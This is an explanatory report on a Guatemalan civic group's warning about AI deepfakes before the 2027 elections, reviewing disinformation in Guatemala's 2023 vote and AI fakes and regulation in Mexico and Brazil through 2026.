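# Acción Ciudadana's warning about AI deepfakes in Guatemala's 2027 elections

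## The November 2026 report and the election it concerns

Acción Ciudadana, a Guatemalan civic group that fights corruption and observes elections, published a report in November 2026 on the risks that artificial intelligence (AI) and online disinformation pose to the country's 2027 general elections. Press coverage of the report puts deepfakes first among those risks. A deepfake is a video, image or sound recording made or altered with AI to make a person seem to say or do something they did not.

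According to *Deepfakes y desinformación* (2026), published by the Guatemalan newspaper Prensa Libre on 27 November, Acción Ciudadana warns about the use of AI and offers recommendations to help citizens identify misleading content, verify it, and avoid amplifying disinformation during the campaign. A search in early December 2026 did not find the full text of the group's report, so its title, authors, method, examples and individual recommendations are unconfirmed.

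The advice asks voters to do three different things. To identify misleading content, a voter has to notice that something about an item is off. To verify the item, the voter has to look for evidence elsewhere, which takes time and some idea of where to look. Not amplifying it mostly takes restraint, because anyone can decline to forward a recording without knowing whether it is real. The same habits apply to misleading content made without AI, such as an old photograph with a false caption.

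### Deepfakes and other disinformation

The newspaper's headline uses two overlapping terms, "deepfake" and "disinformation". "Deepfake" refers to how someone made a recording and what it shows a person doing, while "disinformation" means false or misleading content that people spread on purpose, with or without AI. A comedian's openly labelled imitation of a president's voice can be a deepfake without being disinformation. A genuine video of a street riot, reposted with the wrong date to frighten voters, is disinformation that involves no AI. Some AI-made disinformation is not a deepfake, such as an invented picture of burning ballot boxes with no identifiable person in it.

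Knowing whether AI made a recording does not settle whether its message is honest. Oficina C (2023), the science and technology office of Spain's Congress of Deputies, notes that disinformation mixes true and false content and can succeed without making anyone believe a falsehood, because confusion and distrust may be enough. On that view, a clumsy fake that few people believe could still do some damage, and a campaign built from accurate fragments could do more.

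Deepfake methods differ in how much material they need. Voice-cloning software takes a sample of the target speaking, sometimes only a few seconds long, and computes a set of numbers that captures the sound of that voice. A speech model already trained on recordings of many speakers then uses those numbers to read any typed sentence in an imitation of the voice. A face swap starts from real footage of a stand-in. In the classic method, a neural network learns to compress pictures of both people into a shared code for expression and pose, and learns a separate decoder to rebuild each face. The software encodes the stand-in's face in every frame, rebuilds it with the target's decoder and blends the result back into the picture. Newer tools can work from a single photograph. Lip-syncing redraws only the mouth, so that real footage fits a new soundtrack. Fully generated video needs no footage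 of the scene. Developers commonly add random noise to a huge number of clips and train a model to remove it. The model can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step, guided by a written description or a reference image, until a new scene appears. Both simple and elaborate fakes are in circulation. *Desinformaciones circulantes en Latinoamérica* (2025), from the Argentine fact-checking organisation Chequeado, describes some more elaborate deepfakes that altered gestures and lip movements as well as the voice, which made them more believable.

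### Acción Ciudadana

The group was founded in 1996, the year peace accords ended Guatemala's civil war. It is the national chapter of Transparency International, the worldwide anti-corruption network, and has always worked mainly on public money and public records. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, marked the group's first 30 years with a tribute. The tribute, *Acción Ciudadana*, credits the group with building national networks of social auditors (citizens who check on public bodies) and supporting the law on access to public information. In January 2008 the group opened a centre that gives free legal help to victims and witnesses of corruption who cannot afford to go to court, according to Whistleblowing International Network's *Acción Ciudadana (Guatemala)*. It has also monitored government purchasing and run a confidential complaint line.

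An October 2025 report for Acción Ciudadana gives an idea of how the group works. *Informe de sociedad civil sobre la implementación del Capítulo II (Prevención)* (Spiegeler, 2025) examined how far Guatemala complies with the United Nations Convention against Corruption. The research team read the laws, interviewed officials and filed requests for public information, most of which did not get a satisfactory answer. The report found, among other things, that Guatemala had no law in force to protect people who report corruption, and that many public bodies, especially municipalities, failed to publish legally required information.

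Most of the money for such work comes from abroad. Norwegian and Danish development funds paid for the 2025 report through the UNCAC Coalition, a network of civil society groups that follows the convention. The National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a foundation that the United States Congress funds, gave Acción Ciudadana grants in 2016 and 2017, according to NED's *Acción Ciudadana (AC)*.

Acción Ciudadana's long record in auditing is more relevant to finding out who pays for a political campaign than to determining whether a recording is authentic. The difference matters because the group's election work includes both.

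### The launch of Mirador Electoral

On 26 November 2026, the day before Prensa Libre's article on the report, Acción Ciudadana and three other organisations launched Mirador Electoral, a citizen platform that will observe the 2027 elections. The other three are Copdigua, the women's association Alas de Mariposa, and the Red Nacional de Comisiones y Colectivos Ciudadanos por la Transparencia y Probidad, a national network of citizen anti-corruption groups that, according to PBI Guatemala, formed in 2020.

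International IDEA describes Mirador Electoral as the first national election observation programme, and GNDEM, a global network of citizen election monitors, names it among the groups that observed the June 2023 vote. Prensa Libre's *Mirador Electoral pone en marcha su séptima misión para las elecciones* (2026) reports that the 2027 effort is its seventh mission and will monitor political finance, disinformation, the use of AI, the budget of the electoral tribunal (the Tribunal Supremo Electoral, or TSE) and possible interference by the courts.

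The fullest account of the launch is eP Investiga's *Lanzan Mirador Electoral con una advertencia sobre violencia política*. Manfredo Marroquín, the president of Acción Ciudadana, said at the launch that the observers would follow the whole process. He argued that AI, along with false news, threatens the process because technology plays a growing part in elections and AI lends itself to many kinds of manipulation. He cited Brazil, where he said people had "misused" the technology to deceive voters. International IDEA (2025) documents deepfakes and manipulated audio in the 2024 elections in Brazil and Mexico, but eP Investiga reports no specific case from Brazil or Guatemala being cited at the launch. Marroquín's remarks are therefore better read as a reason to watch for AI fakes than as evidence that they have already affected a Guatemalan vote.

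Marroquín was also worried about political violence, and wanted to know how the tribunal and the security forces were preparing to prevent political killings before any happened. Marroquín asked for clear rules and penalties, and for an end to discretion in blocking some candidacies while allowing others.

Candidates now promote themselves on social media, and Mirador Electoral also intends to examine who pays for this and whether the parties' financial reports to the tribunal match their actual spending. This may be the more practical approach to the problem, because if observers can trace the money behind a misleading advertisement, they learn something about its sponsor whether or not AI made the video. It would help less with content that supporters share for free.

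In August, International IDEA (2026) drew up a similar list of risks, which it treats as connected: disinformation, excessive use of the courts in electoral matters, discretionary application of the rules, opaque political finance, gender-based political violence (including online), fragile parties and falling public trust. A fake recording of a candidate would therefore reach voters who already have other reasons to doubt the process.

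### What Guatemalans elect in 2027

Guatemala holds its general elections in June 2027. According to the Wikipedia article *2027 Guatemalan general election*, voters will choose:

- the president and vice president
- all 160 members of Congress
- the country's 20 members of the Central American Parliament
- mayors and councils in all 340 municipalities

If no presidential candidate wins a majority, a second round follows in August. The constitution bars the incumbent, Bernardo Arévalo, from a second four-year term. The range of offices also affects fact-checking, because a fake about a presidential candidate is likely to draw national newsrooms' attention, while one about a mayor in a small municipality may reach most local voters before anyone outside hears of it.

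The electoral tribunal runs the elections and enforces the campaign rules. Revolorio's *TSE fortalece acciones contra la desinformación electoral*, on the tribunal's own website, describes it as the highest electoral authority, subordinate to no other state body. Citizens help organise the voting through local electoral boards. The tribunal has begun to treat countering disinformation as part of its job, and Prensa Libre's *Campaña anticipada* (2026) reports that it announced an observatory for this purpose in June 2026.

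The tribunal's budget was in dispute when Mirador Electoral launched. Marroquín put the tribunal's resources for this election at about two billion, evidently in quetzales, called the sum "stratospheric" and said citizens should see it well spent. On the same day, Prensa Libre's *Veto al Presupuesto 2027 podría afectar recursos para las elecciones generales* (2026) reported the tribunal's warning that Arévalo's announced veto of the 2027 national budget could cost it election funds. Congress had included an amount in that budget exclusively for planning the elections, and the veto would cancel it. A week later, Arévalo announced an order for transfers to the tribunal to begin before the end of the year, according to Prensa Libre's *Presidente Bernardo Arévalo ordena traslado de fondos al TSE para las elecciones* (2026).

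The previous election also still affects the tribunal, because domestic opponents of the result tried to overturn it. In a case study written before the 2026 selection of new magistrates, International IDEA warned that those opponents were still attacking the electoral institutions and the citizens who had defended the vote.

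## Disinformation in Guatemala's 2023 election

The attempt to overturn the 2023 result followed Bernardo Arévalo's unexpected second place in the first round. *Preserving Elections in Guatemala*, an International IDEA case study (Azpuru and Pinto, 2025), reports that he was eighth in the polls about a month earlier, with less than 5% support. On 25 June he won 11.7% of all votes cast, behind Sandra Torres of Unidad Nacional de la Esperanza (UNE), who had 16%. Blank and spoiled ballots outnumbered the votes for either of them. The tribunal and the courts had already removed several contenders, including Carlos Pineda, who was leading the polls. European Union (EU) observers judged these exclusions arbitrary in the *Informe final* of the Misión de observación electoral de la UE. Voters therefore had a reason to doubt the tribunal before anyone accused it of fraud.

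Arévalo's party, Movimiento Semilla, had campaigned against corruption. Once he reached the runoff, other parties went to court, and so did the Special Prosecutor's Office against Impunity, a branch of the attorney general's office known as FECI. The main events were:

- **1 July.** At the request of nine parties, the Constitutional Court stopped the tribunal from declaring official results and ordered a new review of the tally sheets. The review ended on 6 July and changed very little. In Guatemala City it gave Arévalo 605 more votes, when his national lead over the third-placed candidate was more than 216,000.
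- **12 July.** Minutes before the tribunal certified the first round, the head of FECI announced that a criminal judge had ordered Semilla's suspension over signatures it had allegedly forged when it was founded. The electoral law (Ley Electoral y de Partidos Políticos, or LEPP) forbids suspending a party during an election, and the Constitutional Court protected Semilla's place in the runoff the next day.
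- **13 to 21 July.** Prosecutors raided the tribunal twice and Semilla's headquarters once.
- **20 August.** Arévalo won the runoff with 60.9% of the valid votes to Torres's 39.1%. Torres refused to accept defeat, and the Supreme Court rejected UNE's challenge.
- **29 September.** Prosecutors raided the tribunal again and took 160 boxes holding about 125,000 first-round records.
- **30 November.** Congress stripped four of the tribunal's five magistrates of their immunity. The complaint against them alleged corruption in buying the software for the preliminary results.
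- **15 January 2024.** Arévalo took office after a last attempt in Congress to stop him. Protesters, many of them from Indigenous organisations, had by then been demonstrating for 106 days.

In 2024 a judge barred the four magistrates from office until they could disprove the accusations. By then the tribunal had lost most of its leadership because of the fraud claims, although no review had found fraud.

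### Why the preliminary results were an easy target

Much of that story concerned the preliminary results system (TREP), which publishes provisional figures on election night. Guatemalans vote on paper, and more than 100,000 volunteers count the ballots at the polling stations while party representatives watch. The volunteers write the totals on a tally sheet and sign it. Staff scan the sheet and type its numbers into the TREP so that the public can see a running total within hours. Meanwhile, local electoral boards work through the sheets to produce the official result, which is the only binding one. This takes days and allows parties to raise objections.

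The EU mission found that citizens nevertheless took the preliminary figures as final and official. This left the tribunal open to two opposite accusations. People who thought election night had settled the result could see any later correction as tampering, while a losing party could stress that the figures were provisional and claim that someone had altered them between the polling station and the screen. The accusation that circulated in 2023 was of the second kind, that data-entry workers with party loyalties had used the system to steal votes.

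Honest mistakes also gave the accusers material. EU observers watched the count at 46 polling stations in June and rated it positively at 42, but staff at 11 stations had trouble filling in the tally sheets, and at four stations where the numbers did not match, nobody carried out the required recount. The country had 24,427 polling stations, so anyone looking for a faulty sheet could probably find one. *Desinformación electoral* (Martinetti, Slipczuk and Sohr, 2024), a review of recent elections by Latin American fact-checkers, describes the same tactic of presenting a small irregularity as proof of massive fraud across the region.

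The tribunal had cancelled two tenders for the results technology and then, in December 2022, invited two suppliers to compete for a direct contract. This was legal, and in the observers' view it did not necessarily make the system less reliable. But the tribunal never published the tender documents, the criteria or the outcome of the evaluation. It also announced two security audits and released none of their findings, so when prosecutors later pursued the magistrates over the purchase, the public had few documents to judge the accusation by.

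The system itself worked well. The tribunal ran two large rehearsals before June and another before the runoff. It also gave every scanned tally sheet a hash, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and stored the hashes in a public record that nobody could change undetected. A hash can show that a scan has stayed the same since it entered the system, but not that the volunteers wrote down the right numbers.

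Other checks covered that gap. Party representatives could photograph the sheets and take certified copies. Many polling-station volunteers posted pictures of their own copies, which matched the published results. Fiscal Digital, a citizens' platform, reported that 1,763 volunteers had checked every sheet the tribunal put online. The observer coalition MOE-Gt ran quick counts, in which observers report the results of a sample of polling stations through their own channels. These counts agreed with the TREP and are probably the best evidence against the tampering story, because they did not depend on the tribunal's computers.

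After the runoff, UNE's official account alleged fraud and posted a picture of a tally sheet as evidence. Fact-checkers at La Linterna, an alliance coordinated by the Guatemalan outlet Agencia Ocote, found the original and showed that someone had altered the image, according to Martinetti and colleagues. Publishing the tally sheets had given the forger an image to edit, but it also let the fact-checkers expose the forgery.

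Even a real problem with one sheet would have had little effect on the result. Arévalo won by about 875,000 votes, and an average polling station handled roughly 170 votes that day. Someone would have had to switch every vote at more than 2,500 stations from Torres to Arévalo to produce that lead. UNE representatives were present at all 46 counts that the EU mission had observed in June.

### Net centers and pages posing as news

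Net centers did much to spread the doubts about the count, which had been circulating online since before the runoff. In Guatemala, a net center is a coordinated network of accounts that spreads disinformation or attacks people. According to the EU mission, a "mother account" on X posts a message and secondary accounts repeat it, which pushes the topic into the platform's list of trends, where journalists and ordinary users see it. The networks mixed real people, anonymous accounts and bots. They claimed that the magistrates were biased, that the vote count was irregular and that the results technology was unreliable.

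One anonymous mother account, ¡Yes Master!, regularly announced moves by prosecutors and courts before they happened, and the observers listed 16 accounts that repeatedly amplified its posts. Accounts close to the Fundación contra el Terrorismo, a far-right group, also revealed confidential case information in advance. The mission thought this pointed to leaks from the justice system or collusion with it, but did not establish who was responsible. Followers may find an account's claims about fraud more believable after it correctly predicts a raid.

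The observers also examined one case of automated support. Under a post of 25 May, they found repeated comments, one of which appeared nine times. Of the 101 accounts that had replied, 36 had no followers. Botometer, a program that estimates whether an account is automated, gave 50 of the 101 at least an 80% chance of being bots. Such scores can be wrong, but X had temporarily restricted 91 of the accounts by the next day, which makes the finding more convincing.

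The mission identified 57 Facebook pages that hid who ran them, 15 of which claimed to be news sources. Forty-three of the 57 had appeared between January and July 2023. Together, the 57 pages paid for at least 51 misleading political advertisements containing smears and personal attacks. Many had administrators abroad, including 79 people in Mexico and eight in Peru, and five pages run from Peru became inactive the day after the first round. An administrator's location does not show who paid. Martinetti and colleagues note that political consultants use the same methods in different countries, so a Guatemalan client could have hired a foreign team.

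Some of the false content also used the names of real outlets, including CNN and the Guatemalan news brand Soy502. Readers already trust these outlets' logos, so the author does not have to build an audience. Fake opinion polls worked in a similar way. La Linterna examined supposed polls that favoured Torres and lacked the technical details a real pollster would publish.

A campaign against Semilla needed little new material. In March 2023 somebody created a Facebook page named El Heraldo, which sounds like a newspaper. On 3 August, between the two rounds of voting, the page changed its name to "Con Mis Hijos No Te Metas" ("Don't mess with my children"), and a website of the same name appeared the next day. For several days the page ran paid ads with false claims about Semilla and "gender ideology", shown to users in the department of Guatemala, where the progressive vote was strongest. Earlier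 campaigns elsewhere in Latin America, including Peru, had used similar and even identical images.

A related false claim was that Arévalo would legalise same-sex marriage if he won. Semilla repeatedly said that it would not change the law, and Agencia Ocote's fact-checkers pointed out that only Congress could do so. Torres repeated the claim anyway. LGBT groups told the EU mission that they had held back from the runoff campaign, partly because they feared violence. This is one of the few concrete effects of the disinformation on record.

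Arévalo was not the only target. During the first round the attacks fell mainly on the candidate Edmond Mulet and on the tribunal. MOE-Gt singled out four incidents up to early July:

- a campaign on X to expel the EU observers
- attacks on Arévalo from newly created accounts, under a hashtag that called him a Uruguayan communist
- false information about the United Nations' 2030 Agenda
- a TikTok campaign that published Torres's conversations with other politicians

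Before the vote, all 27 registered parties signed a pact against disinformation. Azpuru and Pinto say that those who later spread it were far-right groups outside the pact. This understates the parties' role, since the altered tally sheet appeared on UNE's own account.

### How far the observers could see

The EU had 136 accredited observers in Guatemala for the June vote and 120 for the runoff. A separate unit monitored social media. Its sample included 319 Facebook pages, 144 public Facebook groups and 144 Instagram accounts. The unit also followed X and TikTok every day by topic. It gathered material using post-collection software and Meta's public ad library, and analysts then read what it had gathered.

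The unit picked pages for their relevance and influence, so its numbers are a minimum count. They do not measure the share of Guatemalan political content that was false or the number of votes that changed. Arévalo won easily despite the campaign against him, and social media also helped him. His TikTok following grew from about 182,000 to 508,000 between the two rounds.

The largest gap in the EU mission's monitoring was WhatsApp, which it left out for privacy reasons. Party members used WhatsApp to share campaign messages in national, regional and municipal groups, and to discredit the electoral process. About 60% of Guatemalans had internet access, and mobile operators offered plans with free use of Facebook, TikTok and WhatsApp. A voter on such a plan can receive a false claim for free but may have to pay for data to open a website that refutes it. According to the mission, La Linterna,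 which brought together five media outlets, had limited reach.

### Whether AI played a part

The observers and fact-checkers who documented the 2023 campaign in the most detail did not identify any specific AI-made fake. The EU mission came closest, writing in one sentence that some malicious users spread false stories across platforms with "manipulated content and deepfakes" and adding in a footnote that X failed to label such content. Its chapter on social media gives no examples, targets or numbers, so readers cannot tell how sophisticated this content was or whether anyone believed it.

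The fact-checkers' review by Martinetti and colleagues discusses AI-made audio and video from other countries' elections in 2023 and 2024, but its Guatemalan examples are the altered tally sheet, the dubious polls and the claim about same-sex marriage. Regional fact-checkers had not seen a large amount of AI-made disinformation by the end of 2024.

Some AI fakes may have escaped notice. Fact-checkers in the region found audio harder to verify than pictures or video, and the EU mission would not have seen a cloned voice sent through private WhatsApp groups. Still, the documented falsehoods relied on ordinary means such as image editing, copied text, recycled pictures, paid advertisements and false names. The 2023 election therefore strongly supports Acción Ciudadana's concern about disinformation but offers very little support for its concern about deepfakes.

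However, AI could make the old methods harder to detect. Repeated comments helped expose the bots under the May post, but a language model can now write a different comment for every account.

### A tribunal that few people trust

The fraud story also reached an audience that was ready to doubt the tribunal. The share of Guatemalans with little or no trust in the tribunal rose from 51.5% in 2006 to 74.7% in 2024, according to the regional survey Latinobarómetro, cited in another International IDEA study, *Guatemala* (Erazo and Texaj, 2026).

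LAPOP, an academic project that polls across Latin America, found a smaller decline. On its scale from 0 to 100, average trust in the tribunal was 50 in 2004 and 48 in 2019, the last time it asked. Average trust in elections fell from 48 in 2012 to 40 in early 2023. The two surveys use different measures, and much of the decline in Latinobarómetro's series may have come after 2019. Distrust also does not always mean belief in fraud. Some people may have lost faith in the tribunal because it disqualified their candidate or because of the corruption allegations surrounding it before the vote.

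Whatever its cause, distrust makes a false claim of fraud harder to answer. The tribunal holds the tally sheets, runs the results system and organises the reviews, so it is the natural source of any rebuttal. But its denial is informative only to people who think it would have said something different if fraud had occurred. Someone who believes the magistrates are corrupt expects them to deny fraud either way, so the denial doesn't change that person's mind. That person can also dismiss further evidence from the tribunal, such as the hash codes and the court-ordered review, as part of a cover-up.

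In 2023 the most useful rebuttals came from people independent of the magistrates, such as party representatives, observers and volunteers with their own copies of the tally sheets. The tribunal's experienced staff also helped, because they could explain how the count worked. Azpuru and Pinto report that by August 2025 the tribunal's IT director, the head of its citizen registry and 30 of its delegates had faced legal trouble over the election. The tribunal's acting president told Azpuru and Pinto that department heads had become afraid to make decisions about the 2027 elections.

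## AI fakes in Latin American elections from 2023 to 2026

AI already played a visible part in Argentina's presidential campaign in 2023, when the country voted a few months after Guatemala's first round. Supporters of both finalists published AI-made posters and memes that few people would mistake for photographs. Someone also put the face of one finalist, Sergio Massa, onto old footage of another man taking cocaine, and fact-checkers exposed the fake by finding the original. Massa lost the runoff to Javier Milei by about 11 points, but the margin doesn't show what effect the video had.

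### Mexico, June 2024

Mexicans voted to fill more than 20,000 posts, including the presidency, on 2 June 2024. The most useful account of AI in that campaign is *Inteligencia artificial e integridad de la información* (Becker Castellaro, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025), a study by International IDEA and the Brazilian university Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV). It draws on news reports, FGV's own studies and FGV's monitoring of social media. Because the examples it collected are not a representative sample, they show what kinds of fakes appeared but not how common they were.

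Much of the deceptive material was financial fraud. Manipulated videos showed President Andrés Manuel López Obrador promoting shares in the state oil company, Pemex, and investment apps falsely attributed to Elon Musk. Facebook users had shared this material more than 2,000 times before Reuters checked it. Claudia Sheinbaum, the governing coalition's candidate, appeared in similar videos. These clips did not mention the election, but the campaign made the candidates' faces familiar, which made them useful to scammers.

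Other fakes were political. One video showed Sheinbaum speaking Russian in front of communist symbols, and another showed her main opponent, Xóchitl Gálvez, holding a national flag with the emblem upside down. Both were similar to attacks that people made on the candidates without AI, such as calling Sheinbaum a communist.

Two German organisations, the Friedrich Naumann Foundation and the German Council on Foreign Relations, identified 44 cases of AI use in local races. In Tijuana, an audio clip supposedly captured the mayor discussing the campaign with a candidate from an opposing party. In San Luis Potosí, a mayoral candidate complained to the national electoral institute that opponents were using AI to attack him. Becker Castellaro and colleagues do not say how the complaint ended.

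The hardest case to judge was a recording of the politician Martí Batres discussing how his party, Morena, chose its candidates. Batres said AI had generated it, and experts told Mexican newspapers that they could not determine whether he was right. He may have been the victim of a fake, or he may have gained from what researchers call the liar's dividend, the benefit a politician gets by dismissing a real recording as fake.

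Campaigns and officials also used AI openly. Gálvez appeared in campaign videos as a digital version of herself called iXóchitl, and said she had practised for debates with simulated questions from her opponent. The electoral institute launched a chatbot, Inés, that let people report suspicious content for specialised companies to check.

Sheinbaum won with 59.3% of the valid votes to Gálvez's 27.9%, a gap probably too large for the known fakes to have decided the race. Mayoral races can be much closer, though, and nobody measured the effect of the local recordings.

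### Brazil's municipal elections, October 2024

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court wrote rules on AI in February 2024, before voting in 5,569 municipalities. Campaigns had to label AI-made content, and the court banned deepfakes that harm or favour a candidate. Fewer AI fakes appeared than expected. The Brazilian Report, a news outlet, cites an FGV study that found most of the AI content that gained traction was satirical and easy to identify.

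The court's rules did not settle how to treat satire, so similar clips could get different rulings. In April 2024 the mayor of São Paulo, Ricardo Nunes, was facing a challenge from Tabata Amaral, who was preparing to run for his office. After he called her the "Barbie of politics", she posted a clip from the film *Barbie* with his face on the character Ken. Nunes's party complained to the electoral court, and Amaral replaced the clip with a version that looked like a crude paper collage. The São Paulo court eventually dismissed the complaint, finding no unlawful intent and treating the clip as free expression. Courts elsewhere in Brazil banned every deepfake, even a labelled or obvious one, according to a legal study that Becker Castellaro and colleagues describe.

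A more serious dispute arose in the runoff for mayor of Fortaleza, when a recording circulated in which the candidate André Fernandes seemed to endorse bribery and vote buying. Fernandes accused his opponent, Evandro Leitão, and Leitão's team on Instagram of fabricating it. He also called a press conference and took his evidence to the electoral court. News organisations asked experts, who could not say whether the audio was fake. Courts rejected many similar complaints that year for lack of evidence or of the technical tools to test a recording.

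Leitão lost one deepfake case from that campaign. In May 2026, more than 18 months after the vote, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE, 2026) unanimously rejected his appeal in a case about a digitally altered image and voice on social media. The law allows a fine for such content. It is unclear whether the case concerned the disputed recording.

Becker Castellaro and colleagues conclude that AI probably had little effect on the results in Brazil or Mexico. They base this on the number and type of cases, since they think it would usually be almost impossible to establish a clear causal link between AI use and an electoral change. They think supply was never the main constraint on disinformation, because someone still has to distribute a false story and find people willing to believe it, and AI had made those tasks only slightly easier.

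### Sexual fakes of women candidates

In Brazil's 2024 elections, deepfakes showed women candidates in compromising or explicit scenes. The Brazilian Report describes women as the main targets of sexual deepfakes. In Mexico, Andrea Chávez, a senator from Chihuahua, reported an AI-altered image that placed her face on another person's half-naked body.

Mexico's electoral institute recorded 205 complaints of gender-based political violence during the 2024 election period, and 42% of them concerned attacks on social media. AI fakes appeared in this setting, but the figure covers insults and threats as well as images, so it doesn't show how many fakes there were. The violence grew more frequent and serious as election day approached, and in some cases included murder.

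Becker Castellaro and colleagues find that fakes of male politicians are often about their political statements or actions, while fakes of women tend to concern sexuality and personal conduct and are usually meant to shame and silence them. Such a fake can hurt a woman even if every viewer knows it is fake, so a fact-check repairs only part of the damage. She also has to spend campaign time reporting the image, getting it removed and pursuing whoever made it. Some women may decide not to run at all. A study of vote shares would miss that effect because it would cover only the women who stayed in the race.

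Mexico's Ley Olimpia of 2020 punishes people who share sexual content without consent, but lawmakers wrote it mainly with real intimate images in mind, and Mexicans were still debating whether it covers AI-made nudes. In a milder case from Mexican campaigns, someone used AI to "beautify" women candidates. Becker Castellaro and colleagues do not necessarily count this as violence, but they think it reinforces the habit of judging women in power by their looks.

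### The rules Brazil wrote for 2026

By early 2026 there were signs that the delayed wave of AI fakes was arriving. The fact-checking organisation Lupa found that AI-made false content in Brazil roughly quadrupled between 2024 and 2025, growing by 308%, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026). The figure also depends on what fact-checkers chose to examine.

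The Superior Electoral Court unanimously approved new rules on 2 March, seven months before the general election (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). The rules amended the existing regulation and kept its ban on deepfakes. The ban covers synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person in order to harm or favour a candidacy. It applies even when the person has consented, according to the text that the TSE (2026) quotes in a May judgment.

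The main provisions on AI in the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) are:

- **Labels.** Whoever is responsible for an advertisement made or altered with AI must say so clearly and name the technology.
- **A blackout around the vote.** From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it ends, nobody may publish, repost or pay to promote new AI content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure. Labelled content falls under the ban too.
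- **Removal.** Platforms must take down content that breaks the labelling rule or the blackout, on their own initiative or on a judge's order. Once they know of an order against one item, they must also remove substantially identical copies without waiting for another order.
- **Proof.** A judge may shift the burden of proof to the person who published an item if the complainant would find it too hard to demonstrate manipulation.
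- **Chatbots.** Companies that offer AI systems may not let them recommend or rank candidates, even when a user asks.
- **Sexual images.** The same companies may not let their systems create or alter sexual or nude images of candidates, or produce advertising that amounts to political violence against women.

The rule on proof addresses the difficulty in Fortaleza. Usually, a candidate who says a recording is fake has to prove it, and experts often cannot help. If the judge shifts the burden, the publisher must explain how and at which stages AI was used to make the recording, and must also show that the information is true. This makes it harder to post a fabrication and benefit from the uncertainty. It could also hurt someone who publishes a genuine leaked recording from an anonymous source, because that person may know nothing about how it was made. The judge decides whether to shift the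 burden and must give reasons. Courts may also sign agreements with universities and other bodies that have digital forensics experts.

The blackout addresses late fakes, since one that appears two days before a vote can spread before fact-checkers or judges finish examining it. The court banned even labelled content so that it would not have to decide in those final hours whether each item was misleading. The ban also makes harmless content, such as a labelled joke about a candidate, illegal for those days.

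The ban on sexual images instead puts a duty on the maker of the tool, and no victim has to complain first. It does little about software that people run on their own computers, because no company handles those requests.

The largest gap in the regulation is private messaging. The rules exempt messages that individuals send privately or in restricted groups, if the recipients agreed to receive them. This protects ordinary conversation, but it also exempts the channels that are hardest for outsiders to monitor. Legal experts quoted by The Rio Times called private messaging apps a grey zone. They also thought the fines were too low to deter abuse, and objected that the rules put most of the enforcement burden on social networks instead of AI developers. Candidates risk more than a fine, because the court can annul a candidacy over a deepfake.

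### How the court applied them

Brazil's presidential race was between the incumbent, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, and Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, the son of former president Jair Bolsonaro. In June, before the official campaign began, the electoral court ordered the removal of an AI-made image that falsely linked Flávio Bolsonaro to the banker Daniel Vorcaro, according to *Brazilian Electoral Court Orders Removal of AI-Generated Deepfake Image* (2026), an automatically written summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

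In July, the Liberal Party's convention in São Paulo showed an AI-generated video in which former president Jair Bolsonaro appeared to urge the audience to support his son. Bolsonaro was in prison at the time, serving 27 years for leading a coup attempt. People at the convention could hardly have believed that he was addressing them freely, but the video was meant to give his son an endorsement with his father's face and voice.

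On 1 September, the court voted four to three not to punish Flávio Bolsonaro over the video, because it was for a private event before his candidacy became official and was not an advertisement for public broadcast (AP, 2026). In a separate vote, the judges decided five to two to define a deepfake in political advertising as AI-made or AI-altered content that has a degree of realism and creates, reproduces or changes someone's image, voice or speech (AP, 2026).

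Realism was a new requirement. Coura's *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake e livra PL de punição* (2026) reports that the majority required both realism and verisimilitude, meaning that the content has to look like something that could have happened. Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026) explains that the ban also applies only to electoral advertising. An obvious caricature now has a defence that the stricter courts of 2024 did not allow, but a realistic endorsement in an advertisement remains illegal even if the person shown approved it.

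The definition mattered beyond the convention. According to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026), more than 50 pending cases could depend on it, including some about videos that simulated political endorsements and polls that did not exist. The ruling came about a month before the first round on 4 October, so campaigns had spent most of the year without knowing exactly what the ban covered.

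Judges were also weighing the ban against free speech. In an August decision on an unlabelled attack video that appeared to use AI, the TSE (2026) set out a principle of minimal intervention in public debate and strong protection for political criticism, even when it is harsh, ironic or unpleasant. Under this principle, a missing label does not automatically justify an emergency order.

On 22 September, 12 days before the first round, the court ordered Flávio Bolsonaro to remove a deepfake campaign video and threatened a fine, according to TARDE's *TSE manda apagar vídeo de Flávio Bolsonaro que associa Lulinha a desvios* (2026). The video linked Lula's son, known as Lulinha, to embezzlement at the social security institute. A removal order stops further views of the original post, but people who have already downloaded the video can still share it in private groups.

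*Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026* (Spagnuolo, 2026) reports that Brazil's electoral courts had received 9,571 cases on disinformation and irregular digital advertising by 1 October, nearly three times as many as at the same point in 2022. Those cases made up 11.4% of the total, up from 4.1%. The percentages imply that the courts' overall caseload was about the same in both years, so the growth was specific to online campaigning. Most of the cases concerned irregular online advertising, including on social media, and the figure does not show how many involved AI. Late in the runoff campaign, the Superior Electoral Court reached a record 804 suits of all kinds, according to *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (Meio News, 2026), which lists deepfakes and the campaigns' WhatsApp channels among the court's challenges.

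### What circulated in Brazil, and with what effect

The fact-checker Lupa and the university FAAP found at least 40 viral AI-made political videos and images between February and June 2026, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026). Some were deepfakes and others gave false information about the election. Detectors, which estimate whether AI made an item, often failed to recognise them.

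Lupa kept a live tracker during the official campaign. It logged 1,423 AI-made election posts from 16 August until the eve of the runoff, 54% of them unlabelled, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026). That is about 20 posts a day. Many people evidently ignored the labelling rule or thought it did not apply to them. The tracker cannot show how many more posts would have gone unlabelled without the rule, and an unlabelled post is not necessarily deceptive.

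*Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione* (Capoccia, 2026), published by the Italian fact-checking site Facta, reports that supporters on both sides used deepfakes of journalists and AI-made avatars posing as political analysts. A fake presenter from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle had already appeared during Ecuador's 2025 campaign. The method resembles the use of CNN's name in Guatemala in 2023, except that AI adds a face and a voice to the stolen logo. Inventing an analyst also helps the forger because no real person can come forward to deny the statement.

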